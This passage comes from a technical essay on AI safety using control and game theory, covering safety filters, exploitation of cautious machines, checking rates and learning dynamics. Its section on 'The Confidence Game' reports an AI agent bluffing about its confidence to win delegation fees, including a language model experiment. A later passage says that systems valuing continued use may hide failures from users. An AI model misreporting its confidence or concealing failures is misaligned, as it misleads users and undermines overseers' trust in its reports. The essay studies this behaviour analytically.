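Their main equations no longer include a worst-case human, and instead treat a driver's response to the AI's advice as part of how the world changes. The filter can therefore learn how simulated drivers usually react to advice, but it doesn't guarantee safety against everything a real driver might do.

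The training method also discounts the future. It gives an action the score

Q = (1 − δ) · ℓ′ + δ · min{ ℓ′, best Q in the next state },

where ℓ′ is the margin in the next state and δ is the discount factor. This can make an unavoidable failure look safe if it is far enough away. Suppose that the margin stays at 1 until a failure n rounds from now, and is −1 from then on. The score is then 1 − 2δⁿ⁻¹. With δ = 0.9, it is negative if the failure is up to seven rounds away, but positive if it is eight or more rounds away. With δ = 0.99, the filter can detect the failure up to 69 rounds ahead. A filter against harms that build up over months of conversation would need a δ very close to 1.

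Looking further ahead also takes more computation. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares a filter that looks several steps ahead with one that checks only the next step. The multi-step filter provides a formal guarantee and lets the robot work closer to obstacles, but it takes longer to compute.

Other researchers apply filters inside the language model. *BarrierSteer* (2026) treats the writing of a reply as a path through the model's internal states and steers that path to keep it in a safe region. It uses a control barrier function b, which is positive inside the region and zero at its edge, and requires

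rate of change of b ≥ −β(b),

where β is zero at the edge and increases with b. The path must therefore slow down as it approaches the edge, and can't cross it. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies the mathematics of safe sets to internal states too. A filter that judges only the text could still approve "take a bowl", since the danger comes from what the child does next.

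Users may also want to set their own limits. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter for robots that takes its failure set from a written instruction, such as "avoid hitting these objects". A single filter is meant to enforce many instructions, including some that weren't in its training data, without adding restrictions nobody asked for.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) gives an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm, rather than a guarantee that it will never happen. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts to describe the agent's situation, such as whether it has backed up a file. The method uses logs of past runs to estimate a range of plausible probabilities for how these facts change, and calculates the highest risk of harm within that range.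 With a chosen level of confidence, the limit holds for any agent that obeys the method's safety filter, so engineers don't have to repeat the analysis for each new model. The paper builds one filter from a scripted agent's logs and tests it with that agent and three open-weight language models.

The limit applies to a single task of bounded length. With a limit of 1% per task, the chance of at least one harm in 100 independent tasks could be as high as 63%. The limit also holds only if the chosen facts include everything relevant and the logs remain a good guide to how people and websites respond.

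### How people can exploit a cautious machine

People may change how they respond once they know how the machine behaves. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* that worst-case control can backfire for this reason. If autonomous cars always give way, drivers can learn to cut in front of them, which may increase the risk for everyone.

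In the model, human drivers and autonomous cars from two large populations meet in pairs, and each is either cautious or aggressive. The table shows the human's reward, followed by the probability of a crash. The numbers come from a simulation of two cars on a narrow road, whose settings produce the same pattern of rewards and risks as a junction with stop signs.

| Human | Machine cautious | Machine aggressive |
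|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 65.5; 0.078% | 17.9; 0.109% |
| Aggressive | 96.8; 0.109% | −69.2; 0.147% |

Zhang and colleagues assume that drivers learn from their rewards but not from the risk of a crash, because crashes are too rare for most people to learn from. Against a machine that is always cautious, aggressive driving earns a reward of 96.8, compared with 65.5 for cautious driving, so aggression spreads until every driver is aggressive. Zhang and colleagues prove this for three standard models of learning and imitation, and for mixtures of them. If 90% of drivers are cautious to begin with, the risk of a crash rises from 0.081% to 0.109% per encounter, an increase of about a third.

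How much this matters depends on the type of encounter. The analysis covers four types, and its figures allow a comparison between an always-cautious machine and the safest alternative that gives drivers no reason to change their behaviour.

| Encounter | Long-run risk if the machine is always cautious | Lowest long-run risk |
|---|---|---|
| Junction with stop signs | 0.109% | 0.086% |
| Narrow road with falling rocks | 0.134% | 0.134% |
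| Lane change | 0.0730% | 0.0728% |
| High-speed lane change | 0.044% | 0.044% |

Always being cautious is the safest policy on the narrow road and in high-speed lane changes, even after drivers have learned to exploit it. In those cases, having one aggressive driver is safer than having two cautious ones. On the narrow road, for example, one driver's aggression settles who goes first and gets both cars away from the rocks sooner. Zhang and colleagues say that worst-case control isn't the safest option for ordinary lane changes, but the difference is only 0.3% of the risk. So their objection is strong for one of the four types of encounter.

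In the abstract of the conference version, Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023) write that worst-case control can have worse trade-offs between safety and performance than a basic method that accounts for strategic changes, which is a fair summary of their results. No drivers took part in the study, though the paper cites experiments in which people exploited bots that always cooperated.

The objection doesn't contradict Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, because the guarantee still holds when more drivers cut in, as long as the allowed actions already include cutting in. The danger is that designers will estimate the allowed actions from how people drove before the autonomous cars arrived. Similarly, in the microwave example, if the chatbot warns the child about every bowl, she may stop listening, and the start is then no longer safe. Bajcsy and Fisac's model can represent this effect, because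 the human's internal state responds to what the AI does, but only if the designer thinks to include it. Designers should therefore check after deployment whether people are still behaving within the assumed limits.

### Replies to the objection

Zhang and colleagues propose making the machine aggressive often enough that drivers gain nothing from exploiting it. At the junction, a driver does equally well by being cautious or aggressive if the machine is cautious 73.6% of the time. If the machine is cautious slightly less often, drivers do better by being cautious, and eventually they all are. The risk then falls to about 0.086%, which is 21% lower than with an always-cautious machine.

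A fixed rate could increase risk if the threshold were misjudged. If the machine were cautious 74% of the time but the true threshold were 70%, all drivers would become aggressive and the risk would rise to 0.119%, which is higher than if the machine were always cautious. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by making the machine more aggressive when too few drivers are cautious, and less aggressive as drivers become more cautious.

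Even so, the machine would have to be aggressive in about a quarter of its encounters, mostly with drivers who had done nothing wrong. A regulator could reasonably refuse to allow this even if it made the roads safer overall. The result also assumes that drivers care only about short-term rewards and that nobody changes their mind during an encounter.

Better bounds on human action are a less drastic solution. A monitor like Tian and colleagues' doesn't give way to a driver who is clearly making room, so drivers have fewer chances to learn that the robot always yields. However, it becomes as cautious as the standard monitor when a driver doesn't fit its model, so someone could gain by driving unpredictably. Tian and colleagues didn't test whether people would learn to do this, because their simulated drivers followed fixed rules.

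In *From Gambits to Assurances*, Hu (2025) argues that robots need strict, clear guarantees under carefully checked operating conditions. He asks whether it is enough for a car to avoid hitting a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, and whether this would be acceptable if the car managed it only by always stopping and waiting. He also argues that robots should learn about the people around them so that they can keep their guarantees with less caution. A car that can tell whether a driver wants to merge or stay in her lane doesn't have to prepare for both. But drivers could still learn to exploit whatever caution remained.

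Zhang and colleagues' cautious machine also gives way more readily than a safety filter requires. A filter allows the car to keep its place in the queue for as long as the fallback policy could still prevent a crash, so a driver who cuts in casually would gain nothing. But a driver who is willing to go to the edge of the safe set will still get in, because a car that must avoid every collision has to give way there. No filter can remove that reward by itself, so somebody has to penalise aggression after the encounter, for example by reporting the driver.

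## Using repeated dealings to make safe conduct pay

A driver who cuts in front of a cautious car may never meet that car again, but a user who deals with the same developer every week can respond to a careless output by taking her business elsewhere. Whether this threat keeps the developer careful depends on how much it values her future business and how likely she is to notice carelessness.

### Trigger policies and the folk theorem

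Under a trigger policy, a player cooperates until the other player breaks an agreed pattern, and then punishes. The user's earlier threat to refuse every output after a first careless one is an example. If the user always discovered carelessness after the round, this threat would work on almost any developer. Being careless once gains the developer 0.5 but loses it 3.5 in every later round, so it stays careful if δ is at least 1/8. With δ = 0.9, the user could even forgive the developer after refusing a single output, because losing that sale reduces the developer's payoff by 3.15 in today's terms, more than the 0.5 it gained.

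The general result is called the folk theorem because the original version was widely known but never formally published (*Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, 2023). *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states it in terms of each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. Any average payoffs that the game allows and that give every player more than her minimax payoff can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the players are patient enough and can see each other's past actions.

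For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin prove the same result for subgame perfect equilibrium. After any deviation, both players hold each other to their minimax payoffs for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the agreed pattern. A player who fails to carry out the punishment faces more of it.

In the checking game, both players' minimax payoffs are 0, the same as in the refusal equilibrium, so no threat is more severe than playing that equilibrium forever.

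This threat can support complete safety, where the developer is always careful and the user always trusts it. But it can also support a pattern in which the developer is careful in one round and careless in the next four, while the user relies on every output without checking it. The user averages 0.16 per round and the developer averages 3.9. If she refuses an output, the developer is careless forever after, so she accepts the pattern as long as her δ is at least about 0.92. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any share of careless rounds below 5/6.

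Repetition therefore makes safe conduct possible without making it likely. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) notes more broadly that Nash equilibrium loses much of its predictive power when a repeated game has so many equilibria.

A known end date can also undermine cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both players betray each other in that round whatever has happened before. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The checking game partly avoids this problem because it has both good and bad one-round equilibria. The players can finish with the spot-check equilibrium if the developer has been careful and with refusal if it hasn't. Being careless in the second-to-last round would therefore mean risking a payoff of 3.5 to gain 0.5.

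### How often the user has to check

So far the user has learned about carelessness without having to check, but in the checking game she finds out only by checking. Suppose she checks each output with probability k, uses the rest unchecked, and leaves permanently the first time she catches a careless one. Let b = 4 be the value of a sale to the developer and c = 0.5 the cost of care. If she stays, a careful developer gets b − c = 3.5 each round, so the relationship is worth V = 3.5/(1 − δ) to the developer at the start of any round.

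Being careful today gives the developer b − c + δV. Being careless gives it b + δV if she doesn't check and nothing if she does, or (1 − k)(b + δV) on average. Care is at least as good if

k ≥ c / (b + δV).

The last column of the table shows how many careless outputs she would use, on average, before catching a developer that was careless in every round.

| δ | V | Lowest checking rate that deters | Careless outputs used before a catch |
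|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 12.5% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.7% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 1.4% | 70 |

With δ = 0, this is the one-round rate of one output in eight. With δ = 0.9, she needs to check only one output in 71 (1.4%) to keep the developer careful, because being caught ends a relationship the developer values. If she leaves for ten rounds instead of permanently, she has to check 2.0% of outputs, and if she leaves for one round, she has to check 7.0%.

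Low checking rates are risky if she misjudges the developer. Suppose she checks 1.4% of outputs because she thinks the developer's δ is 0.9, but it is about to leave the market and cares only about today's sales. It will be careless in every round, and she will use about 70 careless outputs before she finds out.

### Why the threat to check fails

As in the one-round game, the user does better to stop checking if the developer is always careful. She buys a careful output whether or not she has checked it, so the developer can't tell that she has stopped and has no reason to stay careful. The rates in the table therefore deter carelessness only if something else makes her keep checking. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2008), in *The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs*, identify this as a general defect of trigger strategies, which don't motivate players to pay for information.

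Occasional carelessness by the developer would give her something to find, but her threat to leave for good would then discourage her from checking. Suppose the developer is careless one time in eight. When she catches it, she avoids a loss of 0.8 but ends a relationship that earns her 3.4 per round. If her own δ is 0.5, those later rounds are worth 3.4 today, so she would rather not look. If she decided in advance to stay after a catch, the players would be back in the one-round spot-check equilibrium.

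People may check on a partner out of habit, without working out whether each check is worthwhile. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule of thumb in which a player monitors her partner every round until its cooperative actions outnumber its uncooperative ones by a set margin. After that, she cooperates and monitors only with probability p, and if she catches the partner defecting, she goes back to monitoring every round. A partner who knows the rule can behave well until she relaxes and then exploit her for about 1/p rounds. But she also avoids retaliating for accidental lapses that she would have seen if she monitored constantly. Whether such a habit lasts depends on how well its users do compared with people who never check.

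### Ways to restore the threat

The simplest remedy is to lower the cost of checks. If an automatic test cuts the cost of a check from 0.1 to 0.01, the developer's rate of carelessness in the spot-check equilibrium falls from 1/8 to 1/80. If the test is free and runs on every output, it can miss most careless outputs and still deter the developer, because deterrence depends on the probability of being caught. A test that catches one careless output in eight is enough for a developer with δ = 0, and one that catches 1.4% is enough for δ = 0.9, provided the developer can't predict which careless outputs will pass.

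A user can also commit to random checks, as in the earlier example of a software setting. With δ = 0.9, a checking rate of 1.5% is now enough, and she gets 3.9985 per round. Publishing a log of past checks could help her build a reputation for checking, which invisible checks can't do.

Outside penalties work even if the user never checks. Suppose an auditor detects a careless output with probability a after she has used it, fines the developer F and tells the user, who leaves. Care then pays if

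a(F + δV) ≥ c.

With δ = 0.9, an audit that detects 1.6% of careless outputs is enough without a fine. With δ = 0, an audit that detects 1% needs a fine of 50, more than 12 times the value of a sale. The auditor also needs a reason to keep looking, because if it earns money only when it finds a fault, a careful developer will put it out of business.

Accidents can reveal carelessness without an audit, but careful outputs also fail sometimes. If 5% of them do, a user who leaves after any failure will abandon a perfectly careful developer after 20 rounds on average.

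Users can share the work of checking. Suppose the developer chooses care or carelessness once per round for 1,000 users, who all leave if any of them reports a careless output. With δ = 0.9, each user has to check only about one output in 60,000, but each would rather leave the checking to the other 999. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* gives another reason to doubt that large groups will share the work, because when monitoring is noisy, their play should stay close to one-round equilibria.

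Miyagawa and colleagues deal with a harder case, in which checks are costly and invisible and there is no outside auditor. They prove that a folk theorem still holds, however much a check costs. The paper's 2004 version describes how the players can do this:

- In an ordinary round, each player mostly cooperates but sometimes deliberately makes a small deviation, so that there is something to find out.
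- Usually nobody looks. Now and then a public random event, such as a lottery draw, tells everyone to look at the same time.
- A player caught in a small deviation faces punishment with a probability that cancels out what the deviation gained.
- After a look, the players may examine one of their number, who has to choose an action that depends on what another player did. If he didn't look, he may choose wrongly, which lowers his future payoff.

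Players check each other's actions so rarely that the average cost is small even if each check has a high cost, although a higher cost requires more patience. The theorem also requires that players receive some free but noisy information about each other's actions. *A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost* drops this requirement when the cost of each check is small.

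Real users and developers are unlikely to follow such an elaborate scheme, but they could borrow the idea of making sure that checks sometimes find something. An auditor could plant a harmless error in one output in 100 and pay the user slightly more than 10 for each planted error she reports. A check would then earn her, on average, slightly more than the 0.1 it costs, even if the developer is always careful.

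### Reputation when the developer's type is hidden

The user may not know whether she faces a developer who would be careful even when it doesn't benefit them, or one who might only pretend to be like that. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows how much a small doubt of this kind can matter, using the example of a chain store that faces possible competitors in one market after another.

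A competitor that stays out gets 0. If it enters, it gets 1/2 if the store gives way and −1/2 if the store fights. The store gets more than 1 if the competitor stays out, 0 if it gives way and −1 if it fights. If everyone knows these payoffs, the store gives way to the last competitor, because there are no later ones to deter. It then has no reason to fight the one before, and by the same reasoning every competitor enters.

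Now suppose the competitors think there is a 10% chance that the store likes fighting. An ordinary store would fight early challengers to keep later ones thinking it might like fighting. The early competitors foresee this and stay out. According to Kreps and Wilson's formulas, if there are 100 competitors, the first 97 stay out. The 98th enters, and an ordinary store fights it with probability 1/3.

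Similarly, an unscrupulous developer may be careful for years because one careless output would reveal that it is unscrupulous. The user learns nothing about the developer's type from this good conduct, since a principled developer would have behaved the same way. Likewise, in the store example, the competitors still put the chance of a tough store at 10% after 97 quiet markets. In a companion article, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts explore many of the same issues in models with more institutional detail.

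Reputation can also rule out some of the bad equilibria that the folk theorem allows. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) builds on a result by Fudenberg and Levine about a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones. If there is any chance that she is the type who always sticks to her best commitment, and she is patient enough, she gets almost her Stackelberg payoff in every equilibrium. This guarantee protects the player with the reputation, so it needn't make users safe. In the checking game, for example, the developer's best commitment is to be careless one time in eight.

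Cripps and colleagues prove that such reputations don't last when others see only noisy signs of what the player does. Suppose a careful output gives a good result 90% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time. If an ordinary developer were certain to be careful, the user would blame any bad result on luck, and the developer could be careless without harming its reputation. So in equilibrium, it must sometimes be careless. Its results are then slightly worse than those of a principled developer, and after seeing enough of them, the user works out which type she is dealing with.

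For example, suppose she is 90% sure that the developer is principled, and she knows that an ordinary developer would be careful 80% of the time. A good result raises her confidence to about 92%, and a bad one lowers it to about 78%. If the developer is ordinary, her confidence at this stage falls by an average of two percentage points per round.

This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns the average payoff a very patient player expects at the start. A reputation can be valuable for a long time before it fades. It can also last forever if everyone sees every action, because a single lapse then reveals the player's type. Cripps and colleagues suggest that when monitoring is noisy, a lasting reputation needs some process that keeps renewing the doubt about the player's type. A change of management at the developer might do this.

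### The Confidence Game

An AI system's reports about itself can also affect whether people rely on it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who decides whether to delegate each of a series of tasks to an AI agent. The agent knows whether each task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one maximises its fees, which it gets for every delegated task whether or not it succeeds. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees its results only on the tasks she delegates.

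Suppose (with invented numbers) that success is worth 10 to the user, doing the task herself costs her 4 and always works, and the agent's fee is 1. She should delegate if the chance of success is above 70%. The agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. In the last round, her beliefs put her in one of three regions:

- Under distrust, she never delegates, because too many high reports would be bluffs.
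- Under conditional trust, she delegates only after a high report, so a strategic agent always reports high.
- Under blind trust, which is part of the conditional region, she may also delegate after a low report, because she thinks the agent is so able.

If half of the tasks are easy, she needs to believe the agent is at least 60% likely to be honest. At 60%, tasks with a high report succeed 70% of the time. If three-quarters of the tasks are easy, she could delegate every task even if she were almost sure the agent was strategic, because 72.5% of them would succeed.

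Arghal and colleagues solve a two-round version of the game and find that honest reporting by a strategic agent is not an equilibrium in either round. If the user expected honesty, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, so a bluff would not harm the agent's reputation. The next table shows how a strategic agent behaves in the first round if the user delegates only after high reports.

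| Agent's reputation | After a bluff | Hard tasks on which it bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Survives even a failure | All |
| Fragile | Survives a success but not a failure | All if κ is above 1 − ρ, otherwise some |
| Exposed | Lost either way | All if κ is above 1, otherwise some |

Here ρ is the agent's chance of success on a hard task, and κ (kappa) is the weight it puts on today's fee relative to the next one. If the game really has only two rounds and the agent discounts the future, κ is above 1, so the agent bluffs on every hard task whatever its reputation. Repetition restrains the agent only if the second round stands for a long future that outweighs today's fee. Arghal and colleagues suggest reading the second round this way.

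Even then, more patience doesn't make an agent with a fragile reputation more honest. Once κ is below 1 − ρ, the agent's bluffing rate depends only on the user's beliefs, and more patience changes only how often she forgives a failure. The more she trusts the agent, the more it bluffs, until its reputation is robust and it bluffs on every hard task. An agent may also hide its confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.

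Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. It bluffed 72% of the time in states where theory predicts it always would. The model's stated estimate of the user's response helps explain this gap, because it gave her about a 68% chance of delegating after a high report, when she was certain to delegate.

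On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, the game raised its overconfidence from about 10 to 19 percentage points. The difference in its average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139, so its reports also became less useful for telling the two apart. The user was a mathematical rule in the first experiment and no people took part in either, so the results show how a model can respond to being rewarded for delegation, but not how often deployed assistants bluff.

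Arghal and colleagues use the bluffing rates from the first experiment to calculate that a user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. About 71% of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how the model reports could recover only the rest, about 20% of the possible gain. Telling users to be sceptical would therefore leave most of the harm in place.

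A different payment rule could make honest reporting the agent's best policy even in a single round. In the example above, suppose the agent gets its fee of 1 only if it succeeds and pays a penalty if it fails. Without a penalty, it would still bluff, because a hard task earns it 0.2 on average. With any penalty between 0.25 and 9, it gains from delegation on easy tasks and loses on hard ones, so it does best by reporting honestly. But the user in the Confidence Game has no power to impose a penalty, so someone else would have to.

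### When an AI system itself can be deterred

When a user leaves, the developer loses revenue, but the AI system that produced the careless output may lose nothing. The formula for the checking rate applies to the AI system instead of the developer only if V measures something that the system's choices respond to.

This partly depends on how long the system lasts. Suppose the system's δ is 0.9, but after each round there is a 10% chance that the developer replaces it with a new version, and the system doesn't care what happens to that version. Its effective δ is then 0.81, and the lowest checking rate that deters it rises from 1.4% to 2.6%. If the developer replaces it after every round, the rate returns to 12.5%.

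A brand can outlast the people or AI versions behind it. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) describes short-lived owners who each buy a firm's name, honour it and sell it on. If the name is valuable enough, each owner behaves well because nobody would buy a name that an owner had abused. The same reasoning applies to a developer that sells successive versions under one name. An AI system doesn't own its name or receive the money from selling it, so it doesn't have this reason to protect the name.

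Deterrence also requires the user to remember what happened and recognise the system when she meets it again. The system doesn't need to recall past conversations, as long as it expects that carelessness now will have consequences later. But without memory, it can't follow a policy that depends on whether somebody has caught it before.

Finally, the system needs a stake in future use. If training has taught it only to maximise the rating of its current answer, its δ is in effect 0 and the user's threat to leave does not deter it. She can still check outputs and reject careless ones, and developers can use what she finds to train a better version, but neither deters the current version from carelessness.

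A developer could train the system to care about continued use, but that would bring its goal closer to that of the strategic agent in the Confidence Game. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system could acquire such a goal without anyone intending it, since training on human feedback can already produce manipulative and flattering behaviour. Caring about continued use gives the system a reason to be careful when users can easily detect failures, but also a reason to hide failures when users can't easily detect them.

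## Testing whether an equilibrium is stable when both sides learn

Users and developers don't start at an equilibrium. They begin with guesses, adjust as results come in, and get knocked off course by events such as a bad release. A safety claim that relies on an equilibrium therefore has to answer three questions:

- Is the point an equilibrium?
- Does learning lead the players to it from where they start?
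- If a shock pushes them slightly away, do they come back?

Passing one of these three tests doesn't guarantee passing the others. Under a simple model of imitation, for example, the spot-check equilibrium of the checking game passes the first and fails the other two.

### The stability test

The third question has a standard procedure with four steps:

- Write the learning rule as equations for how fast each player's behaviour changes.
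- Find the rest points, where all these rates are zero.
- At each rest point, compute the Jacobian, a table of how much each rate changes when each player's behaviour changes slightly.
- Find the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which describe how a small disturbance develops.

If an eigenvalue has real part r and imaginary part w, the disturbance grows or shrinks like e^(rt) over time t. If w isn't 0, play swings back and forth with a period of 2π/|w|. Play returns to the rest point if every real part is negative and moves away if any is positive. If the largest real part is zero, the test is inconclusive. For two players who each choose one number, there is a shortcut. Play returns if the Jacobian's trace (the sum of its two diagonal entries) is negative and its determinant is positive.

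Under gradient play, each player uses gradient descent on its own cost, treating the other's action as fixed. In the quadratic game between a human and a machine, the Jacobian for this rule has rows (−1, 1/3) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues of about −0.42 and −1.58. Both eigenvalues are negative, so the Nash equilibrium is stable under gradient play.

Chasnov warns that a stable rest point of gradient play needn't be a Nash equilibrium, and that a Nash equilibrium needn't be stable. Suppose one player chooses x at a cost of x² + 2xy, and the other chooses y at a cost of −y²/2 − 2xy. At x = y = 0, the Jacobian of the learning dynamics has rows (−2, −2) and (2, 1). Its trace is −1 and its determinant is 2, so play returns to this point after a small shock. But the point isn't a Nash equilibrium, because with x held at 0 the second player could lower her cost by moving y in either direction. She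 stays only because the first player's reaction to each small step pushes her back. If she learns three times as fast, the second row becomes (6, 3), the trace becomes positive, and play moves away. Steady behaviour in a system's logs therefore doesn't prove that nobody could gain by acting differently.

Chasnov shows that when each player controls a single number, a point that is both stable and a Nash equilibrium stays stable however fast each player learns, but this isn't always true when players control several numbers. Learning speeds can also affect which equilibrium the players reach. In one of his simulations, two players each want to be near a favourite spot on a circle but far from each other. Starting from the same positions, they can reach a different equilibrium when one learns ten times as fast as the other.

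### Learning rules and where they lead

Under replicator dynamics, a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With two strategies, the share x using the first changes at the rate

x′ = x(1 − x) × (payoff of the first − payoff of the second).

Replicator dynamics can describe people copying those who do well, or one person gradually shifting towards what has worked. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) reports that these dynamics converge in potential games, cycle in zero-sum games and can be chaotic in other games. A potential game is one in which a single function tracks what each player gains by switching actions. Common-payoff games are the simplest kind.

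Biologists use a related test that doesn't require specifying a full learning rule. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everybody uses it, any small group that tries something else does worse. In a single population, such a strategy is always stable under replicator dynamics. The test is stricter with separate populations, such as users and developers, because an equilibrium can pass only if every player would do worse by switching alone. This rules out any equilibrium in which a player randomises.

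Logit choice allows for mistakes and experiments by having a player choose each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/T), where T is the exploration rate. If the payoff from unchecked use is 0.1 higher than from checking, a user with T = 0.1 still checks 27% of the time, while one with T = 0.01 almost never does. If T is very large, all actions are about equally likely. When every player responds in this way to the others' choice probabilities, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, which *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) credits to McKelvey and Palfrey (1995). This equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as T falls to zero.

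To use logit choice, players also need a rule for estimating payoffs. In smooth fictitious play, they respond to the average of what others have done. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) states that smooth fictitious play converges to the quantal response equilibrium in zero-sum games on networks. In smooth Q-learning, players keep a running score for each action, weighted toward recent results, and apply logit choice to the scores.

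Many learning rules are no-regret. A player's regret is the difference between what the best fixed action would have earned and what the player earned, and a no-regret rule makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero. If all players use such rules, the record of their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns in which nobody would have gained by sticking to one action throughout. But this guarantee covers only the record as a whole. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that, for a large family of these rules in zero-sum games, play never settles and keeps returning close to where it started.

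*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2003 proof by Hart and Mas-Colell that no learning rule can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player's learning ignores the others' payoffs. The choice of rule is therefore an assumption about how people learn, and it needs evidence. Participants in the experiment on machine speed, for instance, did not follow gradient play.

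### Cycles in the checking game

Suppose large populations of users and developers play the checking game and copy whoever does well. For now, users only choose between using outputs unchecked and checking them. Let x be the share of users who check and y the share of developers who are careless. Checking pays a user 0.8y − 0.1 more than not checking, and carelessness pays a developer 0.5 − 4x more than care, so

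x′ = x(1 − x)(0.8y − 0.1)

y′ = y(1 − y)(0.5 − 4x).

The only rest point with both shares between 0 and 1 is x = y = 1/8, the spot-check equilibrium. The diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero there because a strategy's advantage depends only on what the other population does. The other two entries are 0.0875 and −0.4375, so the eigenvalues are about ±0.196i. Play therefore circles the equilibrium with a period of about 32 time units. When carelessness is rare, users stop checking. Developers then cut corners, users resume checking, and developers become careful again.

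Since the real parts are zero, the test doesn't say whether the circles shrink or grow. Here the equations keep one quantity constant,

5 ln x + 35 ln(1 − x) + ln y + 7 ln(1 − y),

so each path closes on itself and the swings neither shrink nor grow. Suppose a shock raises the careless share from 12.5% to 30% while the checking rate stays at its equilibrium level. Carelessness then swings between 3% and 30% indefinitely, and checking between 7% and 19%. Over a full cycle, users rely on unchecked careless outputs in 10.9% of rounds on average, exactly as in equilibrium. But at the worst point the figure is above 26%, and an audit at the best point would find less than 3%.

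Even this limited regularity depends on both populations learning smoothly. If they instead update once per round by the full amounts in the equations, small swings grow by about 1.9% per round and double in 37 rounds.

If users can also refuse outputs, a few who refuse while the others play the spot-check equilibrium get 0 instead of 3.4, so refusal dies out quickly and the cycle is unaffected. In the near-refusal equilibrium, one eigenvalue is about +0.21, so play moves away. In the refusal equilibrium, where both players get nothing, all three eigenvalues are negative (−0.1, −0.5 and −0.8), so play returns to it after any small shock. It is the only one of the three equilibria to which play reliably returns.

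### How exploration damps the cycle

Smooth Q-learning adds a term to each equation that pulls players towards choosing at random. For users it becomes

x′ = x(1 − x)[0.8y − 0.1 − T ln(x/(1 − x))],

and the developers' equation changes in the same way. The new term makes both diagonal entries of the Jacobian −T, so the eigenvalues have a real part of −T and swings die out. The table shows the rest points when users can use or check and both populations have the same T.

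| T | Users who check | Careless developers | Eigenvalues | Time for a swing to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | ±0.20i | Never |
| 0.01 | 13.0% | 10.1% | −0.01 ± 0.18i | 69 |
| 0.05 | 17.0% | 2.6% | −0.05 ± 0.11i | 14 |
| 0.1 | 27.3% | 0.3% | −0.10 ± 0.04i | 7 |

Exploration also makes developers more careful, but only if users explore. If only developers explore, 12.5% of them are still careless, the rate at which users are indifferent between checking and not checking. Users who explore check more often than their payoffs justify, which deters developers from being careless. This does not imply that inattentive users make AI safer, because mistakes in logit choice move users towards checking half of the time, whereas a tired user is more likely to skip checks than to add them.

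The damping is a general result. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, show that if both players explore, smooth Q-learning can't cycle forever in any two-player, two-action game. They believe an earlier study mistook slow convergence for a permanent cycle. In the checking game at T = 0.01, a swing takes about two full cycles to halve, so a short record would also look like endless cycling.

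*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) extends the result to networks of players whose interests are opposed once their payoffs are suitably rescaled. If every player explores, play converges exponentially fast to a single quantal response equilibrium from any starting point. In terms of incentives, the two-action checking game belongs to this class, because multiplying the user's advantage by five gives 4y − 0.5, which has the same form as the developer's 0.5 − 4x with the sign reversed. In the paper's simulations, exploration by one player stopped the cycling in a two-player game, but exploration by three players in a network of seven left some of the others without a unique outcome.

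### Critical transitions

When players want to do the same as each other, exploration can have a more dramatic effect. Suppose (this example is invented) that a service is worth more to each person when others also rely on it, as with an AI assistant that a whole office uses to share work. If a share p of people rely on it, relying is worth 4p to each of them and costs k. With logit choice, the rest points satisfy

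p = 1/(1 + exp(−(4p − k)/T)).

At k = 2, there is always a rest point where half of people rely on the service. If T is 1 or more, this is the only rest point. If T is below 1, it is unstable and there is a stable rest point on either side of it. At T = 0.5, the stable points are at about 98% and 2% reliance. Reliance returns to the high level after a drop to 51%, but falls to the low level after a drop to 49%, so an equilibrium that is stable against small shocks can still fail after a large one.

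Now suppose the cost of relying on the service slowly rises, with T fixed at 0.5. The last column assumes smooth Q-learning.

| Cost k | Share relying | Share below which reliance collapses | Time for a small dip to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 1.7 |
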